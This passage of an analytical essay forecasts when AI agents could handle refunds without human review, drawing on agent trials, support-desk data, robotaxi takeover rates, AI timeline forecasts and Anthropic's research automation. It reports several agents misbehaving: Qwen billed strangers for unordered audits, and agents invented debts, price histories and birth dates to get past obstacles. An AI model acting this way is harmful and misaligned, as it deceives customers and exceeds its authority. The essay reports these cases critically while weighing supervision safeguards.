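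In August, the seven agents each received $300 and were told to make as much money as they could. According to Bottleneck Labs, they sent 2,797 emails and earned no revenue, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Qwen 3.8 offered to audit strangers' code. When email providers began blocking its messages, it sent 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for audits nobody had ordered. It had assessed whether this was too aggressive and classed it as a legitimate sales action. The testers canceled the invoices and stopped the run.

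The agents' computing cost about $2,800, nearly eight times the $360 they spent on everything else. Computing for each agent cost about $400 over three days. If the agents in Andon's trial had similar computing costs, computing was their largest expense and even Fable was far from making a real profit.

### Which of these failures would matter on a refund desk

Finding customers was the most common problem, but it matters least to a refund desk, which receives requests without having to look for them. It also makes the revenue figures hard to interpret. The seven August businesses attracted 11 real visitors in total. Even if 4% of them had bought something, the expected number of sales would have been 0.44, so zero revenue is almost no evidence of whether the products were good.

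Idleness should also matter less, because a queue of requests gives the agent its next task. It could still cause trouble with tasks that aren't in the queue. For example, the agent might promise to ask the warehouse about a missing parcel, then leave the customer waiting because nothing reminds it to follow up.

False claims are a serious problem in any unsupervised function. Qwen invented debts, Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and in Andon's trial Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused to. Most of these false statements helped the agent get past an obstacle or earn money. A refund agent judged by how fast it closes cases would be under similar pressure, so audits should check what it tells customers as well as what it pays them.

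Poor judgment of cost matters most directly for refunds. The office shopkeeper gave discounts to whoever asked persistently, and its AI manager replaced many of those discounts with refunds. Customers who ask for refunds are often upset and sometimes dishonest. A few hundred ordinary test cases might not include anyone who lies as inventively as Anthropic's staff did, but the real customers would include such people once word spread that the agent was generous.

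These trials can't show how close agents are to running an established function, even excluding the easy failures. Apart from the shops, they lasted between one and a few days, and they covered only a handful of models. A model with a 45% chance of making a profit from each of five businesses would still lose money on all five about 5% of the time. Nobody gave human founders the same $1,000, rules and 77 hours, so there is no human score for comparison. The agents also started without the customers, written procedures and past cases that an existing support desk has.

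### Customer support

Support desks provide a more direct comparison, although most published figures come from vendors. Intercom reports that its AI support agent, Fin, resolved an average of about a quarter of conversations when it came out in 2023, about half in late 2024, and about two-thirds in late 2025.

In log-odds, that is a rise from −1.1 to 0 to 0.7, or about 0.75 a year. This pace is between the slow curve from the MIT worker study (0.4 to 0.5) and the curve based on METR's slope with a seven-month doubling time (1.0). Under the refund desk claim, the agent can hand over at most 5% of requests, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.9. At 0.75 a year, Fin's average would reach that level in late 2028. At the slightly slower pace of the second half of the period, about 0.6 a year, it would do so in the second half of 2029. These dates are close to the corrected benchmark forecast,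 which is mildly reassuring because the two estimates come from different data.

But they are probably too early for refunds. Many of Fin's conversations are questions it can answer from a help page, with no payment involved. Intercom, which charges its clients for each resolution, also counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, and some of those customers must have given up. Suppose 67 of 100 conversations count as resolved, but ten of those customers left without a proper answer. The agent's error rate on the 67 conversations would then be 15%, while the refund firm's claim requires a rate below 1%.

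The software company Salesforce reported in early 2025 that the agent on its own help site resolved 84% of conversations and passed only 2% to a person. The other 14% were neither resolved nor handed over. A handover rate of 2% is well within the refund firm's limit of 5%, so that limit is of little use without an audit of the cases the agent doesn't hand over.

The payments company Klarna adopted AI for customer support faster than most companies, then partly reversed course. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its support chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Use could rise this abruptly because a company can switch on software for all its customers at once. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that a focus on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna kept the assistant but began hiring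 people again so that customers could always reach a person. A forecaster scoring the prediction "AI runs Klarna's support" would have to decide whether it came true in 2024, came true and then failed, or never came true because people had handled the other third of the chats throughout.

Employment has changed far more slowly than one might expect from the vendors' figures. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that the number of call center workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though that doesn't prove the chatbots caused it. In the Philippines, the industry's association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry.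 So why is it still growing?* (2026).

A high resolution rate can coexist with a small fall in employment because many call centers mainly answer the phone, where AI arrived later than in chat, and many firms don't use AI at all. AI also resolves the quick cases first. If half of a desk's cases take two minutes each and the other half take ten, an agent that resolves every quick case removes 50% of the cases but only 17% of the working time. The change across the industry has therefore been gradual, even while individual firms were making abrupt changes.

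### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the best precedent for removing human supervision entirely. For years its test cars carried a safety driver who could take over. California requires companies to report how often drivers do so, which is in effect a public intervention rate.

| Period | Miles per takeover, Waymo in California |
|---|---|
| September 2014 to November 2015 | 1,244 |
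| 2016 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 7,965 |

Companies decide for themselves which takeovers count, so these figures are better for following one company than for comparing several. Between the first period and 2020, Waymo's rate of takeovers fell by a factor of 24, halving about every 13 months. In October 2020, after years of improving reliability with a driver in every car, Waymo opened a service with nobody at the wheel to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Observers could see from the reports well in advance that this was coming, but they could not tell how many miles per takeover would be enough.

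The rate then got nearly four times worse in 2021, when Waymo was doing far more of its testing in San Francisco. The city is harder to drive in than suburban Phoenix because its streets are steeper and more crowded. Waymo didn't open its driverless service there to everyone until June 2024. Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, five years after the first driverless service in Phoenix.

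Proof of safety came even later. In RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Waymo reached roughly that distance only in 2026, and even one death would have meant failing the test. Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates can take fewer miles. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo had to remove the drivers long before it could collect that evidence, whereas a firm that handles refunds can let an agent decide thousands of cases while people still approve each payment.

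Waymo then lost some of its gains in November 2026, after several of its cars drove into a freeway construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred its driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, though it said nobody had been hurt. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of them with no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

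An average over 270 million miles did not predict this, because closed freeways are a tiny part of those miles. A firm should list unusual conditions like these separately when it writes down a threshold. The change on city streets was abrupt in each place but gradual across the country, while the change on freeways was abrupt and then reversed.

A refund desk could easily follow the same course. The firm might stop reviewing small domestic refunds in 2027, foreign ones a year or two later, and disputed ones in the 2030s. A new kind of fraud might force it to start reviewing one group again. A single date for the whole desk would be too late for most requests and too early for the hardest ones. A more useful forecast would give a date for each group and the chance that the firm brings its reviewers back within a year.

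## Judging the forecast by the record of earlier ones

After the corrections for real work, the refund desk is most likely to run without supervision in 2028, with a one-in-three chance of 2030 or later. Other forecasters have given dates for other AI milestones, and enough of those dates have passed to show which kinds of forecast tend to be too early and which too late.

### What timing forecasts rest on

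Some forecasters extend a trend. In August 2026 three members of the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an "automated coder". This is AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Their simplest method starts from "uplift", the number of times faster programmers work with AI than without it, and assumes that the part above 1 doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is now *u*, has to reach *U*, and the part above 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

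*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

The weakest assumption is today's uplift. One METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff put it at 4 on average in an April survey. The forecast date moves to May 2029 with a starting uplift of 1.2, or to autumn 2027 with 4. Surveys like this can be badly misleading. In an early 2025 METR experiment, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it was making them faster.

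Other forecasters model how AI speeds up its own development. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the same group, now Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The prediction depends heavily on a single outside estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, and on the assumption that faster research will lead to still faster research. Better models help researchers find improvements faster, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so the acceleration could fade.

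Expert surveys give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel, asked when AI would outperform strong professionals (the 90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2047. A survey's accuracy depends on respondents thinking hard about the question and knowing the latest results, and often they don't. The panel's median forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours, but a model had already reached 3 hours in April, when polling had just begun.

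Company plans are the remaining basis for a forecast. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Such plans are useful because a company knows things about its next models that outsiders don't. Their weakness, in this case, is that OpenAI will also decide whether it has met the goal.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the milestones

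| Milestone | Who gave the date | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland, August 2026 | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably 2027 |
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Superforecasters, experts and the public | 2028, 2030 and 2037 |
| Outperforming strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Superforecasters and experts | 2047 and 2050 |

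The superforecasters gave 2028 for software tasks and 2047 for professional work in general, so the choice of milestone alone moved their date by 19 years. The gap was 69 years in an older survey of AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that the survey's 2023 respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task in 2047 and labor to be fully automated, which also requires firms to use the machines, in 2116. Even for the same definition, changing how the survey framed the question could shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

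Forecasters still disagree after their definitions are matched. Kokotajlo and Lifland work on the same model for the same organization, yet their medians for an automated coder are more than two years apart. Lifland gives a 10% chance that it arrives before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after October 2070. Forecasters disagree even more about the broad milestone. In November, members of the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The superforecasters' median is about twenty years after that date. Much of that gap comes from disagreement about whether AI will sharply accelerate its own development. The forecast for the refund desk depends less on this question, because it needs only about five more doublings on an existing trend.

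A forecaster who borrows one of these dates should also check what the milestone compares. The automated-coder milestone compares AI with people working without AI, not with people supervising AI. An AI company could therefore pass it and still have good reasons to check the code, just as an unreviewed agent on the refund desk does better than people working by hand before it is good enough for the firm to drop review.

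### How the scored forecasts turned out

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. The table gives some of his results, along with one from Epoch AI, which scored a survey of 421 people about AI in 2025.

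| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Median in Epoch AI's survey | 40% by end of 2025 | 41% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
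| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The biggest miss was in mathematics, where the researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries, and gave a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

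Todd gives two reasons for forecasting progress that was too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd also underrated early gains. On a trend that is straight in log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%, so very low scores on a benchmark may soon rise steeply.

Respondents to Epoch AI's survey did much better than Todd's account would suggest. They answered around the start of 2025, and their median forecasts were close to the results on four of five benchmarks. They predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and the best score was 81%. They were far off only on Cybench, a set of security challenges, where they predicted 62% and the best score was 82%. Most had found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI,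 and half expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030. They may have done well because they followed the field, or because fast progress matched what they already believed. Either way, following recent trends was enough to predict most benchmark scores a year ahead.

Even this group underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

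Predictions that AI would work on its own have mostly been premature. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve well-known predictions and had settled five by August. It marks four as missed: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one success was on a kind of benchmark, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The sample is small, and probably bolder than average because the site picks the most publicized predictions. Some of the misses were also close in certain settings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026.

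Forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate AI's benchmark scores and revenue and to overestimate how much work it would do independently. The refund desk example helps explain this combination. A firm there starts to profit from an agent whose work is reviewed when the agent's success rate reaches 31%, so AI companies can earn a great deal of money long before anyone stops checking the work.

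Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. The AI Futures Project has measured the same kind of error in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that the quantities they had predicted were changing about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to 75%. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. That made *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts Todd examined, though many readers had thought it extreme.

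Even forecasts of specific events in the coming year are fully right only about half the time. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it has made since 2018.

For the refund desk, the benchmark part of the forecast may be too slow and the step to unsupervised work too optimistic. Correcting these errors would shift the date in opposite directions, so there is little reason to move the central date but good reason to widen the range. The central date, mid-2028, is about 19 months away. If the wait turns out half or twice as long, the date falls in autumn 2027 or early 2030, and several of the forecasts above were off by more than a factor of two.

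### Cotra's forecast and its revision

Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 people in Epoch AI's survey. On January 14, 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra explained on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours, and set the median slightly higher in case progress had sped up.

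Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra decided that 24 hours was far too low and guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours at the end of the year. In November METR reported a horizon of up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks.

The revision made the forecast worse, judged by that number. The January median was less than a fifth of a doubling too low, while the revised figure of 100 hours is 1.9 doublings too high. That is almost seven months of progress at METR's latest pace. At that pace, the horizon would reach about 35 hours by December 31, which is still inside Cotra's January range.

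The measurement behind the revision was also weaker evidence than it looked. The January forecast of growth from five hours to 24 by the end of the year implies a doubling about every 5.7 months. At that rate, a model released at the same time as Opus 4.6 would have reached just under seven hours. That is within METR's very wide range for Opus 4.6, so the result was compatible with the forecast and didn't by itself justify multiplying it by four.

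But Cotra had other reasons. Opus 4.6 had solved most of METR's longest software tasks at least once, and agents elsewhere had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra also argued that very long projects split into shorter pieces more easily than one-hour tasks do, so horizons might grow faster once agents could handle tasks of about 80 hours.

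The revised forecast may have been right about how fast time horizons would grow but wrong about how long they would be. Growing from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires doubling every 3.5 months, almost exactly the 3.6 months that METR reported in November. But if horizons doubled at that rate and reached 27 hours in November, Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of about four hours on the new tasks, not 12. The new tasks were apparently harder for their length. Cotra had specified tasks like the ones METR already used and had warned that METR might struggle to make more of them, so nobody can settle the revised forecast properly. A forecast about a refund desk would be hard to settle for the same reason if the firm changed which cases count as refunds halfway through.

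### AI research inside Anthropic

Research at an AI company is the closest example so far of AI taking over a whole business function. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

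That is a rise of at least 3.5 in log-odds in six months, more than the refund desk's fastest curve rises in a year and a half. Someone who watched only this share would have seen almost no change until February. But the share of work that AI leads can jump in a way that ability can't, because it changes whenever managers decide to hand over more.

Other records inside the company changed earlier. Anthropic reported in June that over the past year its staff had corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, the share that Claude completed without corrections rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May. The exact figures are uncertain because a Claude model judged the outcomes and the mix of tasks changed over time. Still, anyone inside Anthropic who followed the corrections had months of notice that the company could soon hand over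 more work to Claude. Outsiders got that notice only in June, after the share had begun to climb.

Models remained weakest at choosing what to work on. Anthropic asked models what to do next at 129 points where a researcher had gone off course. A judge that knew how each session had ended preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The test favors the models because it includes only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, but it does show improvement.

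METR then examined whether all this was making Anthropic's models improve faster. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the question and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they estimated that the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

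Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the drop could be because Anthropic's older models scored too low on the company's index, which would exaggerate the speedup, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

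METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The assessment is the best outside evidence available, but readers have to take its main judgment partly on trust.

### What forecasters had expected

Few forecasters had predicted a doubling. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. The AI Futures Project takes METR's report to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the project had given that outcome a less than 4% chance in its most aggressive forecast. Lifland and colleagues responded by publishing possible explanations for their model's error, but said they couldn't yet choose between them.

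Anthropic had given earlier hints. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before, when it described Claude Opus 5.5, the company had put the speedup at 1.5 or more. Staff had also been reporting large gains since the spring, but outsiders had reasons to discount them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined a staff survey that Anthropic had used to report a fourfold gain in output. Taken literally, the figure meant that AI was as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely, but said in advance that accepting it would mean radically earlier dates.

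The staff's figures and METR's estimate are closer than they seem, because people are only one of the inputs to AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more researchers would have to get done for overall progress to double. Better methods and more computing power both improve models, so methods alone would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, methods improve with the square root of the work, so researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done. Ideas also run out faster at the higher pace, so Cotra's rough figure is ten. Anthropic's staff now informally put the figure at about 12. The two figures are close, but Cotra calls the first very uncertain, and people are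 poor judges of their own speedup.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic had defined "dramatic acceleration" in advance in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling risks from its models. The version in force since July sets two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the speedup came from AI doing the research, rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

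Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. In its filing for a stock market listing, which came out the same week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)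 called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

The policy's wording allows both readings. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. METR's central figure on the index is 1.9, not 2, and AI's part of it is about 1.7. But the policy also counts progress that the company expects, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The policy also requires only that AI's role be plausible, and does not specify that AI must account for the whole doubling. Judging from Cotra's summary of the policy, Cotra's reading seems slightly stronger.

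A more basic objection is that the pace may not have changed in the way METR describes. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks the scores of its unreleased models rule this out. For the public data, nostalgebraist proposed a one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, which would also mean that AI's own contribution explains less. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to test either idea.

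A measurement with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether a ratio has reached 2. A threshold therefore needs a rule for uncertain results, which should depend on the threshold's purpose. If crossing it should trigger extra caution, as at Anthropic, it makes sense to act once the upper end of the range passes the threshold. A firm that wants to dismiss its reviewers should wait until the lower end passes it.

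### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On September 6, 2026, it announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do research jobs under human direction, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher several days.

The goal had a date, which many company predictions lack, and OpenAI published data about its agents along with the announcement. But the definition gives no success rate, so an agent that finishes one three-day task in five fits it as well as one that finishes four in five. That omission matters a lot, because OpenAI later reported a 35% success rate without help even on tasks of four to eight hours. Outsiders can only accept or reject OpenAI's word about the research intern, whereas Anthropic's threshold had a number and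 an outside examiner, and people could at least argue about whether the company had passed it.

The same problem applies to the March 2028 goal. If OpenAI announces an automated researcher that month, a forecaster can count the announcement as evidence about unsupervised work only after learning how often people stepped in.

### Warning signs and rules for a firm

The refund firm can avoid OpenAI's problem by writing down its test before seeing any results and having someone with no stake in the outcome score it. Cotra's case shows why the firm should also keep a fixed sample of old requests and run every new model on it, even after moving on to a harder sample. Without that overlap, the firm could mistake a change in the requests for a change in the agent.

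The intervention rate is the most useful measure to track weekly, because at Anthropic it changed before responsibility did. It should count the changes reviewers actually made, since people can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hurts their work. The firm should also audit some cases that reviewers passed without changes, in case the rate is falling because they have stopped reading. A falling rate on disputed refunds would be a stronger sign than a falling rate on easy ones.

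Another sign is that the firm's own test is saturated. In August, Anthropic said that its most concrete tests were reaching their limit, and it lowered its confidence in its own assessment (Benzinga, 2026). If the newest agents all score 100% on the firm's sample, the firm can no longer use it to measure progress and should collect harder cases at once.

Partial handover matters too. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Similarly, staff on a refund desk might begin approving the agent's decisions in batches, which would reduce supervision well before anyone announced that it had ended.

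Most of these forecasters would have done better to publish a range than a single date. Cotra's January range contained the November result, while the revised figure was only "over 100 hours". But the probabilities a forecaster gives to outcomes at the ends of the range must also be accurate. An outcome given less than a 4% chance should occur in fewer than one in 25 such forecasts, so when one does occur, there is as much reason to doubt the model behind the forecast as the new evidence.

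Revising on a schedule, such as every quarter, keeps one impressive release from driving the forecast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) is a good example of how to document a revision. It lists the reasons Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The authors switched to METR's newer tasks, added three models and shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That last change removes 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at the new pace. It came from a judgment about the target instead of a measurement of progress, so a reader can reject it and still accept the others.

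Between revisions, the firm can grade its forecast the way the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*. Suppose it predicts in January 2027 that its agent will improve from handling 90% of refunds correctly to 95% by July, and the agent reaches 93%. In log-odds, the agent improved by 0.39 instead of the predicted 0.75, or 52% of the expected pace. It would reach 98.96% in August 2028 at the predicted pace, but in January 2030 at the measured one. Half a year of data isn't enough to rule out August 2028, but the firm should at least stop planning around it.

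Some events should prompt a revision before the next quarter. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing these events in advance and suggest two for AI in general: agents completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. For the refund desk, suitable triggers would be the intervention rate halving between two model releases, a new kind of fraud appearing, or a competitor publishing audited results after removing its reviewers.
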